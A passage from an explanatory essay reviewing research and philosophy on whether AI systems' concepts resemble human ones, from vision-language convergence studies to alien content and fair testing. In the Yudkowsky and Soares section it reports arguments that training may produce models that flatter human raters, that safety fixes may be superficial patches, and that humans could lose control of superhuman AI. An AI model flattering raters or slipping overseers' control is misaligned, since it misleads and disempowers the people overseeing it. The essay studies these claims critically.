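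*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) offers a partial defence by attributing at least part of the fall to scale, since finding the same ten neighbours out of 15 million is a far stricter test than finding the same ten out of 1,024. Koepke and colleagues agree that the test becomes stricter, and they found stable agreement when they let the number of neighbours grow with the collection. But with a fixed number of neighbours, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections. So two models of the same type can agree on close neighbours even in a large collection, but vision models and language models don't agree with each other at that level of detail. Longer captions helped only up to 100 to 250 words.

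Researchers also disagree about whether language models still grow more similar to vision models as they improve. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer followed this trend when ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute the weak trend to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between a model's score on a general knowledge test and its similarity to a vision model was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful descriptions written by people. Shortening those descriptions to a tenth of their length reduced the correlation only to 0.59. With good captions, the neighbour score rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

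On this evidence, models that learn from pictures and models that learn from text share broad categories but arrange the members of a category differently. Their similarity can grow as the models become more capable. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models were more similar before any training (0.864 on a measure of layout) than after it (0.612), so part of the similarity comes from how engineers build the networks rather than from learning about the world.

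Models could also become more like each other without becoming more like people. In Li and colleagues' video task, models shared more errors with each other than with people. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared vision models with human judgements of similarity and found that a model's size and design made essentially no difference to the match, while its training data and the task it learned mattered much more. This is evidence against the idea that differences will shrink as models grow, though they could still shrink as models learn from more human material. The paper also found that a simple mathematical adjustment, fitted to one set of human judgements, improved the match on two others. The networks apparently already contained much of the structure in human similarity judgements but gave its parts different weights.

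### Finding the odd one out

The most direct comparisons of how people and machines organise objects use the odd-one-out task, in which a participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato, milk and a table. Most people would presumably pick the table, because the other two are food. If wine replaces the table, the tomato may become the odd one out, because milk and wine are both drinks. The third object changes which features matter when comparing the other two, so many choices together reveal which features people use.

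To recover those features, researchers give every object a score on each of a few dozen dimensions and adjust the scores until they predict people's choices. They calculate the similarity of two objects by multiplying their scores on each dimension and adding the products. Suppose the tomato and the milk each score 2 on a dimension later named "food", and all other scores, including the table's, are 0. The similarity of tomato and milk is then 2 × 2 = 4, and the other two pairs get 0. The predicted probability that people leave out the table is *e*⁴/(*e*⁴ + *e*⁰ + *e*⁰), or about 0.96. Researchers name each dimension only after fitting the scores, by looking at the objects that score highest on it.

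The human data come from the THINGS project, which collected 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects from 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). People often disagree on this task. From how often they agree, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) estimates that no model could predict more than about 68% of individual choices, compared with a third by guessing. Predictions based on language models' representations fell below the 68% ceiling.

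Du and colleagues gave two models the same odd-one-out task with the 1,854 objects in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the models were ChatGPT-3.5, a language model, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also handles images. From each model's choices, the researchers derived 66 dimensions, many of them easy to name, such as "animal-related" or "fine-grained pattern". The resulting arrangement of objects closely matched the one derived from people, and also matched activity in brain areas that respond to particular categories, such as faces and places. Xinhua (2025) reports that models handling images as well as text made choices more consistent with people's. This is probably the best evidence that training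 on human material brings models closer to people, but both models are now several generations old.

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, found a looser match in an image classifier called VGG-16. The classifier only labels pictures, so they inferred its choices from its representations, treating the two most similar pictures in each set of three as the pair that belongs together. They did this for 20 million sets, drawn from 24,102 photographs of the same 1,854 objects. The inferred choices yielded 70 dimensions, compared with 68 for people, and the two patterns of similarity correlated at 0.55.

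When raters judged what each dimension was about, most of the human dimensions concerned meaning, such as whether something is food. More of the network's dimensions were visual, such as roundness or greenness, or combined appearance and meaning. Four other networks showed the same visual bias. The bias was smaller, but still present, in CLIP, which learns from images paired with written descriptions. Someone who expects the gap to close could fairly point out that adding language reduced the bias and that VGG-16 learned only to sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

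### Similar on average, different in particular

Two overall patterns can match closely and still differ seriously on particular objects. The 1,854 objects form about 1.7 million pairs, and each object appears in only 1,853 of them, or roughly one in a thousand. A model could place armchairs among the birds, and its correlation with people would barely change.

Mahner and colleagues found disagreements of this sort by looking at individual pictures. One of the network's dimensions seemed to match the human "animal" dimension, but some pictures of animals scored very low on it, while pictures of cages and mesh scored high. People do not disagree with each other about whether a cage is an animal. In many other cases, the network and people picked the same odd one out but used different dimensions to do so.

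A defender can reply that people may differ from each other in the same way, some relying more on looks and others on meaning. These studies can't rule that out, because they pool thousands of people into one set of dimensions. Each participant made about 380 choices on average, far too few to work out a separate set for each person. Nobody can tell from the pooled data whether VGG-16's visual bias lies outside the range of individual people or near one end of it. This is also a problem for the defender, who needs to show that machines fall within the human range, not just that they resemble the average.

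Comparing blind and sighted people makes the reply more persuasive. Like a vision model and a language model, they learn from different information about the same world. When blind and sighted people sorted animals by colour, their results barely resembled each other, yet nobody thinks this makes blind people's concepts alien. Some of the fine-grained disagreement between vision and language models could likewise be an ordinary effect of learning from different sources. This doesn't explain the cages, because the network and the sighted participants both worked from photographs.

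Another reply is that the network has the concept of an animal and makes mistakes about cages. But it might instead have a concept that covers "animal or cage" and be applying it correctly. The armchair labelled "ostrich" has the same ambiguity. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that measures of similarity can't resolve it, because they record only what the network responds to. Wentworth could say that "animal or cage" is not a natural abstraction, so the network's concept must be of animals. But that assumes networks learn natural abstractions, which is the point in dispute.

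### Sharing words and sharing their use

Language models may not avoid these problems, even though they learn from people's own descriptions of the world. *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* reports that they arrange concepts in much the same way as WikiData, a public database of facts. But WikiData records what people collectively write down, and a model could reproduce it without applying words to new cases the way people do.

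*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) found a gap of this kind in GPT-3. The study used several tasks, including listing features, rating pairs and comparing three items at a time, to work out how people and the model organise a set of concepts. People contradict themselves too, especially about borderline cases, but in this study their answers gave much the same organisation whichever task they did. The organisation from GPT-3's three-way comparisons accounted for 82% of the variance in the one from people's feature lists. The organisation from another of the model's tasks accounted for less than half of the variance in those from its own feature lists and three-way comparisons. The model's three-way comparisons were therefore closer to people's feature lists than to its own answers on that other task.

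GPT-3 is an old model, and those who expect convergence can reasonably say that later models may be more consistent. They can also say that if a model has the same concepts as people, it doesn't matter whether it got them from the world or from people's descriptions. The source would matter for a system trained mostly on other data, such as protein structures or factory sensor readings. Huh and colleagues expect convergence only among systems built to do many tasks, and accept that a specialised one may do better with shortcuts "detached from reality". Their argument therefore gives little reason to expect human concepts in such a system.

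## The view that machine concepts are alien in kind

A system trained on factory sensor readings would have little in common with people beyond the physical world it measures. Some researchers think that systems trained on human language are alien too, because they don't learn language as people do. In its most general form, the argument has three premises:

- People have similar bodies, senses and brains, develop in similar ways, and live among others who correct them when they misuse a word.
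- Machines share none of these things in the same way.
- Training settles how a machine behaves only on the kinds of case it covers.

On this view, if all three are true, a machine's agreement with people on those cases is not evidence that it will agree with them on other cases.

The premise about training is true of any learner, including a child. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed why with an invented word, "grue", which Eklund's *AI and Alien Languages* uses to discuss machine meanings. Something is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so examples alone can't determine which of the two concepts a child has learned. Children still come to use "green" as other people do. On the alien view, this is because humans naturally extend examples in the same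 way, and because other people correct children when they don't.

The argument therefore depends on the differences in origin and on the assumption that nothing else would lead a machine to extend examples as people do. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis contradicts that assumption, because it holds that the structure of the world is enough to make a machine do this. Human language might also be enough, or nearly enough. People blind from birth lack one of the shared senses, yet they reason about colour much as sighted people do. This suggests that not everything listed in the first premise is necessary, but it is only weak evidence about a system that has none of those things.

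The conclusion is also too strong. If a classifier correctly labels thousands of new photographs of armchairs, it will probably be right about the next ordinary one. A more defensible conclusion is that agreement on tested cases is weaker evidence about a machine than about a person. A teacher can infer a good deal from a few correct answers because students who give them usually understand the rest. Nobody has comparable experience with machines. Some researchers test language models for "potemkins", which are cases where a model fails on a concept after passing questions that would convince us a person understood it.

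Understood this way, the argument supports two of the readings of "alien". If it is right, machines will differ more from people on untested cases than people differ from each other, and their errors will follow patterns that no person's errors show. It gives no reason to think that machines have concepts people can't express, because even a very odd concept can be easy to define, as Goodman's one-sentence definition of "grue" shows.

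### Yudkowsky and Soares

The best-known advocates of the alien view are Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. Their book argues that people would by default lose control of a superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) breaks the core argument into three premises. The first is that current methods produce AI systems with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high reward in training. The second is that a world arranged to suit such drives would be nearly worthless to people, and the third is that a superintelligent system could bring that world about. Only the first premise bears on concepts, and it is more about an AI's drives than about how it classifies things.

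The book's online supplement argues more broadly that language models are unlike people inside. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a language model to an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a bar will say. She could become very good at this without getting drunk, and being drunk would make her worse at it. A model that learns to predict many different people doesn't have to become like any of them. People can predict an angry friend by imagining their own anger, because all human brains have the same basic structure. A model starts with nothing like a human brain, so it has to predict people some other way.

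The analogy is fairly persuasive about feelings, but it counts against the view that machine concepts are alien. To predict the drunks, the actress needs an excellent grasp of what drunkenness is and how it shows, so she has the concept without being drunk. If language models are like her, they may well understand "drunk" and "angry" as people do, and differ only in how they reach their answers. Their concepts would then be alien in structure only if the unfamiliar method led to errors of a kind that no person makes.

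MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) gives a reason to expect such errors. Wrong beliefs lead to wrong predictions, which training corrects. But if a system's goal matches the intended one in every training case and differs only elsewhere, training will not reveal the difference. Yudkowsky's example is human evolution, which selected for reproductive success but produced people who invented contraception.

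The essay also explains how a machine could learn a slightly wrong concept from human feedback. Suppose people rate a model's answers as helpful or unhelpful, and regularly mistake flattery for help. The concept that best predicts their ratings is "what raters call helpful", which includes flattery. A model that learned this concept would match the ratings perfectly without having learned the concept the raters meant to teach.

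This claim is narrower than the view that all machine concepts are alien. Yudkowsky's own reasoning implies that the concepts a system uses for prediction should become accurate, because observations correct them. He has since written that he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI system. He expects larger differences in concepts that depend on the thinker, such as "easy to understand", which a machine may lack if nothing in it corresponds to effort. This is similar to the objection that Wentworth's hypothesis works better for "tree" than for "justice".

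In MIRI's essay, Yudkowsky also predicts that correction will often be superficial. He expects that training a system out of dangerous behaviour in simple test settings would produce incoherent "local patches", which would fail once the system became much more capable. He argues for this prediction but doesn't test it. If the same were true of concepts, each correction would fix one case and leave the underlying concept unchanged. They would then be alien in the sense that the explanations we would offer a person would not correct a machine's concepts.

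Carlsmith doubts that current methods must produce strange drives. Models learn from vast amounts of human writing before anyone trains them to be helpful, so they probably acquire concepts such as honesty early, and later training can draw on them. Evolution could not have aimed people at genetic fitness in this way, since nobody had that concept until recently. Carlsmith also notes that researchers who look inside models often find representations they recognise, though he concedes that researchers are more likely to notice and report familiar ones.

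Carlsmith's most direct reply is that models trained to behave well in one set of cases also behave fairly well in somewhat different ones. He thinks that being human-like essentially consists in this kind of generalisation. Such generalisation is evidence against the claim that agreement on training cases shows nothing about others, but it doesn't settle what happens in the very different cases that worry Yudkowsky and Soares. Carlsmith himself finds it plausible that the motivations of current systems would seem quite strange if we really understood them.

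### Content that people cannot express

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2024) argue in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that AI systems could have alien content, which means that their words or other outputs could have meanings unlike any that people have. A machine that confuses help with flattery is a less radical case, because people can describe its concept.

Their mildest example is a program that investigates why lifespans are falling in a community. It searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic records, and identifies one crucial factor. It lists some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system as instances of this factor. If the factor is an undiscovered disease, people need only name it. But if it doesn't fit any existing category, such as "disease" or "violence", people would struggle even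 to work out what sort of thing they were looking for. They would at least know that the program was sorting things into a category, and might learn the category from examples.

A map-making system that was free to redesign its maps might merge relations of space, time and politics until nobody could recognise the results as maps. Cappelen and Dever add that ordinary-looking output doesn't guarantee ordinary content. When a program prints "Lucie is high risk", the English words may express something other than their usual meaning.

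*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on a University of Chicago website, gives three reasons to expect advanced systems to have unfamiliar concepts. First, there may be many ways to divide up the world, and the human way partly reflects human needs and brains. Second, other concepts may be more useful for hard problems. Third, the world may be very different from how human concepts represent it, in which case a system that models it better will depart from those concepts.

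The essay argues that the effect should be much stronger in some areas than in others. People have replaced their concepts of fundamental physics since ancient Greece, but not their concept of a dog. Once a system can reliably pick out dogs, the features people use may already be the best ones for the task, so its concept need not become stranger as the system improves. If this is right, researchers are most likely to find alien content in theoretical science and mathematics, and least likely to find it by comparing how people and machines sort photographs of animals.

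The new concepts would be alien in content only if people could never acquire them, and none of these reasons shows that. The essay compares an advanced AI system to a modern physicist who arrives in the year 500 with some electronics and tries to explain how they work. The physicist would probably fail because the listeners wouldn't know the necessary physics, but they would be able to learn it.

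### What gives an output its meaning

Metasemantics is the study of what gives words their meaning. On one theory, the name "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of earlier uses leads back to him. A system has alien metasemantics if its outputs get their meaning in a quite different way from human words. For example, GPT-3 learned partly from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the way Common Crawl extracts and stores text might help to determine what "snow is white" means when GPT-3 produces it.

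Alien metasemantics and alien content can occur separately. GPT-3's sentence might get its meaning in an unfamiliar way and still mean that snow is white. Alien metasemantics therefore doesn't make a concept alien on any of the four readings. But it makes a machine's concepts harder to infer from its words, because the usual reasons for taking a speaker at their word may not apply.

But not just anything can give something a meaning. Cappelen and Dever imagine someone who claims that a pet rock means that it is snowing, because the position of a rock's quartz crystals determines what it means. They want to explain what is wrong with this claim without assuming that all meaning works as human meaning does, so they describe an AI system that helps to guide the global economy. Its outputs mean probability distributions over sets of strategies for certain games, such as, in a simple case, 70%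 for one set and 30% for another. The outputs have this meaning because of both the simulated games that the system plays, internally and with other systems, and the way stock market indices typically react to its outputs.

These facts leave open why the distributions count as meanings. Cappelen and Dever propose an answer based on what content is for. Attributing content to people lets us assess whether their actions and changes of mind are rational. The economic system does not act or form beliefs as people do, but we can assess how well it guides the economy and reorganises itself to spot new opportunities. The distributions are its content if treating its outputs as distributions over strategies makes the best sense of that assessment, a role the quartz crystals do not play.

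This works well as an example of alien metasemantics, but it is less convincing as an example of content that people can't express. Game theorists already work with probability distributions over strategies and could presumably write out any that were not too large. The redesigned maps are a better example of inexpressible content, though they are much further from any existing system.

### When communication remains possible

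Cappelen and Dever think people could communicate, at least loosely, with a system that had alien content. Exact translation would be impossible, since it requires the same content on both sides. But people could look for content of their own that resembles the machine's, overlaps with it or does a similar job. For example, if I hear your "ouch" as a report that you are in pain, I have mistaken an exclamation for a statement, but I have understood you well enough to help.

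People could also try to acquire the machine's content. They could easily define a new word, "gloobish", as "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". Anyone could then use the word, but they would have no better idea of what the feature is. To make the content their own, they would have to stand in the right relation to the machine's use of it, and which relation is right depends on what gives the machine's outputs their meaning. Interacting with the machine for a while might be enough. But it might not be if those meanings depended on conventions of trust and truthfulness, because AI systems may be unable to take part in such conventions.

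Both approaches require some similarity between the role content plays for the machine and the role it plays for people. Where these roles don't match directly, Cappelen and Dever propose looking for a match at a more general level. If a machine has nothing like action or evidence, for instance, one could ask what these do for people and look for something in the machine that does the same. Cappelen and Dever see no limit in principle to how far this search could go, but allow that it might fail for a sufficiently strange system.

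Cappelen and Dever are optimistic about existing systems, which they call "fundamentally different, but not alien". People built these systems for human purposes, such as telling ducks from other things and malignant tumours from benign ones, so they have recognisable abilities at their core. The same reasoning suggests a partial solution for anyone who wants to forbid a machine to harm people when it lacks the concept of harm. One could look for the machine's closest concept to harm and check whether facts about human flourishing determine that concept's content.

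### Eklund's objections

Matti Eklund, a philosopher at Uppsala University, also believes that alien languages are possible, but he objects to the search through ever more general levels. Cappelen and Dever hold that something makes words mean what they do, something else makes that so, and so on without end. Meaning would then depend on an infinite chain of facts, which many philosophers consider impossible. Eklund suggests instead that there is one general theory of what determines meaning in any language, and that theories about particular languages are special cases of it, so no chain arises.

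Eklund also doubts that AI is needed to show that theories of meaning are too centred on human beings. Philosophers already have Swampman, an imaginary exact physical copy of a person that comes into existence by chance. A theory on which thought requires an evolutionary history implies that Swampman has no thoughts, which seems wrong. Eklund considers Swampman a better example than an AI system in some ways, because Swampman is so similar to us that it is hard to deny that he thinks, whereas talk about what an AI system means may be just a convenient way of speaking.

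Eklund sets a stricter standard for alien content. He calls a language alien only if its structure differs from ours. Its sentences might not be built from anything like names and predicates, or it might have no sentences that can be true or false. A language with a word like "grue" isn't alien by this standard, even if people find the word too strange to learn, because the word is still a predicate that applies to some things and not to others. The factor behind the falling lifespans isn't alien either, and neither is "animal or cage", the odd concept that an image classifier may have.

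A language that looks odd isn't necessarily alien either. In a language that allowed sentences made of two names, "Socrates Plato" might simply mean that Socrates and Plato are the same person, which we can say in English. Conversely, sentences that look like ordinary English could have an alien structure. Eklund derives this possibility from the theory, associated with Noam Chomsky, that people learn language with the help of inborn structures specific to it. Language models learn by general methods, so if the theory is correct, their sentences might lack the structure that ours have. But Eklund regards this as speculation, and says the most reasonable view may well be that a model's sentences mean what the same sentences mean when people produce them.

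He sees less reason to expect a familiar structure in a language that a machine developed for itself. His general case for alien languages is that the arguments against their possibility fail. That is a reason to take alien content seriously, but not evidence that any existing machine has it.

### Teaching a machine's concepts to people

If people can learn a machine's unfamiliar concepts, those concepts are not alien in content, whatever their origin. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn such concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero had no human games to imitate, so it is a promising place to look for concepts that people lack.

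Lecture slides from Brown University describe how the method finds a concept. In each position, AlphaZero prefers some lines of play to others. The network represents the preferred line by one list of numbers, *z*⁺, and a rejected line by another, *z*⁻. A concept is the smallest set of weights, *v*, for which

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

Here the dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. Suppose the preferred line has the values (3, 1) and the rejected line has (1, 1). Weights of 1 and 0 give scores of 3 and 1, so the first number distinguishes the two lines. The method imposes the same condition at each later step of the two lines, up to a maximum depth. The resulting weights pick out something that is more active in the network when it represents the preferred lines.

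The researchers then selected concepts that seemed both teachable and new. They tested whether a concept was teachable by training an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and estimated whether it was new by comparing AlphaZero's games with human ones. They then tried to teach the concepts to four leading grandmasters. The players tried a set of puzzles based on the concepts, saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then tried a second set on the same concepts. All four did better on the second set.

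The grandmasters learned from examples, without definitions, which is how Cappelen and Dever suggest people might learn the factor behind the falling lifespans. Their improvement is encouraging evidence that people can learn a concept that is absent from human play. But four players are too few to rule out that some of the improvement came from practice. A version of the "grue" problem also applies, because choosing AlphaZero's moves in a handful of new positions doesn't show that the grandmasters would choose them in every position where its concept applies.

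The result is also limited because the researchers discarded any concept that a weaker version of AlphaZero could not learn, which probably removed many that people could not learn either. Chess is also a favourable case, because human players and the program follow the same rules and play to win, so they already have the similar roles that Cappelen and Dever require.

John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim propose a more general approach in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). They start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and argue that both need new words, some to teach human concepts to machines and others to let people refer to machine concepts. To demonstrate the idea, they added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those words. One word let them control the length of the model's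 answers, and another made its answers more varied.

People already understand length and variety, so these demonstrations show that a new word can change a model's behaviour, but not that it can teach people an unfamiliar concept. A word for a machine's own concept could easily end up like "gloobish", which people can use without knowing what it means. To test whether people had learned the concept, researchers would have to ask them to apply the word to new cases without the machine's help and compare their answers with the machine's.

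## The view that the answer depends on how the comparison is made

Comparing people's answers with a machine's is informative only if both had a fair chance to show what they know. Some researchers think that many reported differences come from tests that didn't give both that chance. A stronger version is that nobody can say whether machine concepts are alien until someone specifies the test. The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, defends the more modest claim and gives examples of tests that misled researchers.

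### Competence and performance

A system's competence is what it knows, and its performance is what it does when someone tests it. The distinction comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" by accident still knows the past tense of "swim". Most English speakers stumble over "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died", which follows rules they know but overloads their working memory. But an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

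To tell these cases apart, psychologists remove the obstacle and test again. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. In experiments, babies stared longer at objects that seemed to float than at supported ones, which suggests that they did expect things to fall. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but their vocal tracts are also poorly suited to speech. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, so chimpanzees probably do differ from children in grammatical competence.

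Firestone wants researchers to treat machines as they treat babies and chimpanzees, by looking for obstacles before concluding that a machine lacks a human ability. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction, between lacking an ability and failing to show it, to language models.

### Three ways to make a test fairer

One way to compare them is to give machines human limits. A network receives every number in an image file, whereas a person sees the image on a screen, through eyes that blur most of it. An ordinary screen shows 256 levels of each colour, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest step it can display is about 0.004. The changes that made AlexNet classify other images as ostriches averaged less than two steps. Some such changes are smaller than one step, so the screen can't show them, and a person's failure to react to them is weak evidence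 about how that person thinks. Firestone describes an experiment in which the altered pictures had to fool networks whose input first passed through a model of the human retina. The changes needed were larger, and a cat altered to be classified as a dog began to look doglike to people too.

Firestone also suggests testing people under the same limits as machines. Many classifiers have to pick one label from a fixed list, even for a picture of meaningless stripes. If a network labels the stripes "crossword puzzle", it has no way to indicate that they only look a bit like one. When people had to choose from the same labels, they agreed with the network more often than chance. A classifier also ranks all its labels, while researchers usually ask people for just one. Suppose a picture shows a teapot with the surface of a golf ball, and a network labels it "golf ball" while people say "teapot".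 Firestone expects that people would also rank "golf ball" highly if asked for a full list. Similarly, one person looking at Michelangelo's *David* might say "man" and another "marble", even though they see it the same way.

A fair comparison sometimes requires different materials for each group. Psychologists who study how rewards affect learning give water to rats, stickers to children and money to adults, since rats don't value money. Firestone applies this principle to an experiment on recognising objects from small pieces of a picture. People could recognise an aeroplane from a piece showing its cockpit and wheel, but their accuracy fell sharply when the piece was slightly smaller. Networks' accuracy fell gradually, and the experimenters concluded that people rely on discrete features in a way networks don't. But they had selected the pieces by testing people. When other researchers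 selected pieces by testing a network, its accuracy fell just as sharply.

The last example removes one difference, but if people and networks need different pieces, they must find different parts of a picture informative. Firestone accepts this but considers it less important than a difference in how recognition works. But it matters a good deal for comparing concepts, because what a system uses to sort things is part of its concept.

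Researchers can also be unfair by comparing machines with an idealised human, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, he complains that critics examine machines' scores sceptically but pay little attention to how researchers choose and score the human comparison. Firestone gives the example of Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how well they match human and monkey behaviour and brain activity. A small child would almost certainly score low on behaviour, despite having a human brain.

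### Whether perception is part of the concept

Firestone treats the limits of the eye as superficial because he is interested in mental processing. That makes sense for a psychologist who wants to know whether networks are good models of human thought, but it is less convincing when the question is whether two systems have the same concept.

By Firestone's reasoning, blindness from birth is a limit on input, but it also keeps people from knowing what colour many animals are. Limits on perception affect what people learn, and eventually what they know. The same could be true of a network that has learned from details no eye can detect.

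Adding a model of the retina also produces a different system from the one that failed. A delivery robot sees the street through its own camera, so it doesn't help a pedestrian that the robot would have recognised them with human eyes. To find out what the robot will treat as a person, we need to test it with the input it will actually get.

The bolder version of the view is therefore right if "alien" means distant from people. That distance depends on the items and conditions, and a network can be close to people with a retina in front of it and far from them without one. Both results are facts about the network, and neither is its "real" distance. But this doesn't show that every difference depends on the test. A pattern of errors that no person shows under any conditions would be a difference in structure, however researchers described the test.

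### When an odd response may not be a mistake

A network that responds to details people can't see may be picking up something real. Buckner builds on experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, who altered pictures to fool one network, then trained a second network on those pictures with the wrong labels. A picture that looked like a cat to people might be labeled "dog". The second network had never seen a correct label, yet it classified unaltered pictures correctly much more often than wrong labels should allow. This suggests that the changes contained information about dogs that also occurs in ordinary pictures of dogs.

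One critic replied that the information had leaked from the first network, which had learned from correct labels and was used to choose the wrong ones. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this description, but answered that the only useful information that could have leaked was in details people can't see. In another experiment, they removed such details from the training pictures. Networks trained on the edited pictures were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary ones.

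Some researchers think the details are noise, and others think they are real patterns in the world. Buckner adds that they may be artefacts, which are regular patterns produced by how an instrument or network processes its input. For example, an approaching train's horn sounds higher than it really is, and someone who didn't know why might think the horn itself had changed. Once people understood the effect, they could use it to measure speed.

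An artefact can also appear when engineers approximate a signal by adding smooth waves together. For a signal that switches between −1 and 1, the approximation is:

(4/π) × (sin *x* + (sin 3*x*)/3 + (sin 5*x*)/5 + …)

The sum of five waves rises to about 1.18 just after the signal jumps to 1. The sum of 125 waves still reaches about 1.18, but closer to the jump. The extra 0.18 isn't in the signal, yet it reliably shows where the jump is. Whether it is a mistake to rely on such an overshoot depends on the purpose. Buckner points out that it could help someone time a heartbeat but seriously mislead someone who needs the heartbeat's voltage to set a pacemaker.

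People have reason to trust the features they notice, since evolution favoured noticing the ones that helped their ancestors survive. But other features may still be useful, especially in subjects such as protein folding, where people find the patterns very hard to grasp. Buckner concludes that researchers need to know where a network's unfamiliar patterns come from before deciding which ones to use. He suggests looking for the same pattern in many different kinds of network, because one that appears in all of them is less likely to be an artefact. One altered picture often fools several networks, which is some evidence against an artefact, but networks of similar design could share one.

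Even if this argument is right, "ostrich" is the wrong label for an armchair, because the network's task was to name the object in the picture. But what the error shows about the network's concepts depends on its cause. A real pattern that people could never learn to recognise would be evidence of alien content, whereas an artefact would mainly be evidence about how the network processes pictures.

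### Differences that remain

Firestone expects some differences to remain, such as in judging whether two shapes are the same. In a 2018 study, nine image networks performed at or barely above chance on problems of this kind. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Blurry eyesight can't explain why people did better, and people and networks chose between the same two answers.

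Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, argue that such differences are common. They acknowledge later reports of networks that could judge sameness, but those networks were tested on pictures very similar to their training pictures. Networks often failed when the shapes were less similar, and some failed even after training on every set of shapes except the one in the test.

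In another experiment, people learned to identify a figure made of connected lines and then saw two altered versions of it. In one, a single line had moved from above its neighbour to below it. In the other, two lines had moved, which changed more of the picture but left every line above or below the same neighbours as before. People often mistook the version with the same arrangement for the original, but rarely the one with a different arrangement. Networks mistook both for the original, even after training on such arrangements. People and networks seem to have learned different things about the figure, since no small detail or restricted list of labels would explain the difference in their answers.

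Bowers and colleagues also challenge the idea that training explains why networks rely less on shape than people do. Firestone notes that networks can learn to classify by shape if nothing else predicts the label. But researchers took a network trained this way, froze 49 of its 50 layers and taught it new objects. Whenever other features, such as the position of a coloured patch, also predicted the label, the network relied on them, while people learning the same objects relied on shape.

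Some of their evidence supports Firestone, however. Networks can memorise labels for about a million pictures of random dots, which no person could do. When researchers made the networks' units noisier, added a narrow channel like the optic nerve and limited how active each unit could be, the networks learned real pictures much more easily than random ones, as people do. But the changes did not make the networks any better at recognising degraded pictures, so that difference from people remained.

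### Whether better training would help

The commentaries published with the article disagree about how much these failures reveal. Anderson, Storrs and Fleming describe a network trained on the correct answers about how glossy surfaces were, which did not predict people's judgements, and another that learned only to summarise and predict pictures, without being told about gloss, which made the same pattern of errors as people. The first network's mismatch with people therefore came from how it learned, rather than from something that all networks lack. Yovel and Abudarham suggest training networks on video from cameras worn by infants, which would be closer to human experience than a collection of photographs. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend networks as a general framework for psychology because they can represent so much.

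*Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) argues that as networks become larger and more accurate, their strategies are becoming less like people's. It proposes better data and learning methods as a remedy. None of this shows that the differences are permanent, and the experiments on shapes and figures predate the largest current models. But even if the remedy works on future networks, that wouldn't show that earlier ones had human concepts.

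### Tests that favour the machine

Unequal tests can also make machines look more human than they are. Bowers and colleagues criticise Brain-Score for averaging over many kinds of picture, which hides what a network relies on. In an experiment with a different measure of similarity, researchers added a patch of pixels to each training picture that gave away its category. If the patches were in the right places, a network that classified pictures by them could match a monkey's brain activity as closely as a network trained on ordinary photographs.

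Mayo (2026) argues in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* that data are poor evidence for a claim if the method had practically no chance of finding flaws in it. In a comment on her post, Bowers applies this principle to Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's behaviour in psychology experiments. Centaur made better predictions than established psychological models in 159 of 160 experiments. But when Bowers and his colleagues asked it to recall lists of digits, it often recalled 256, while people recall about seven. Bowers says a journal editor rejected their criticism partly on the grounds that nobody should expect Centaur to behave like people in extreme situations. Bowers replies that it is not extreme to expect a model of human memory to have a limited memory.

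### Conditions for a fair comparison

The human side of a comparison needs as much care as the machine side, and Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, offer a framework for it. Evidence about whether machines share human concepts is stronger if it meets these conditions:

- People and the machine can both detect the differences between the items. If researchers limit the machine's input to achieve this, they also report how it does without the limit.
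- Both can give the same answers, with comparable time and the same number of guesses.
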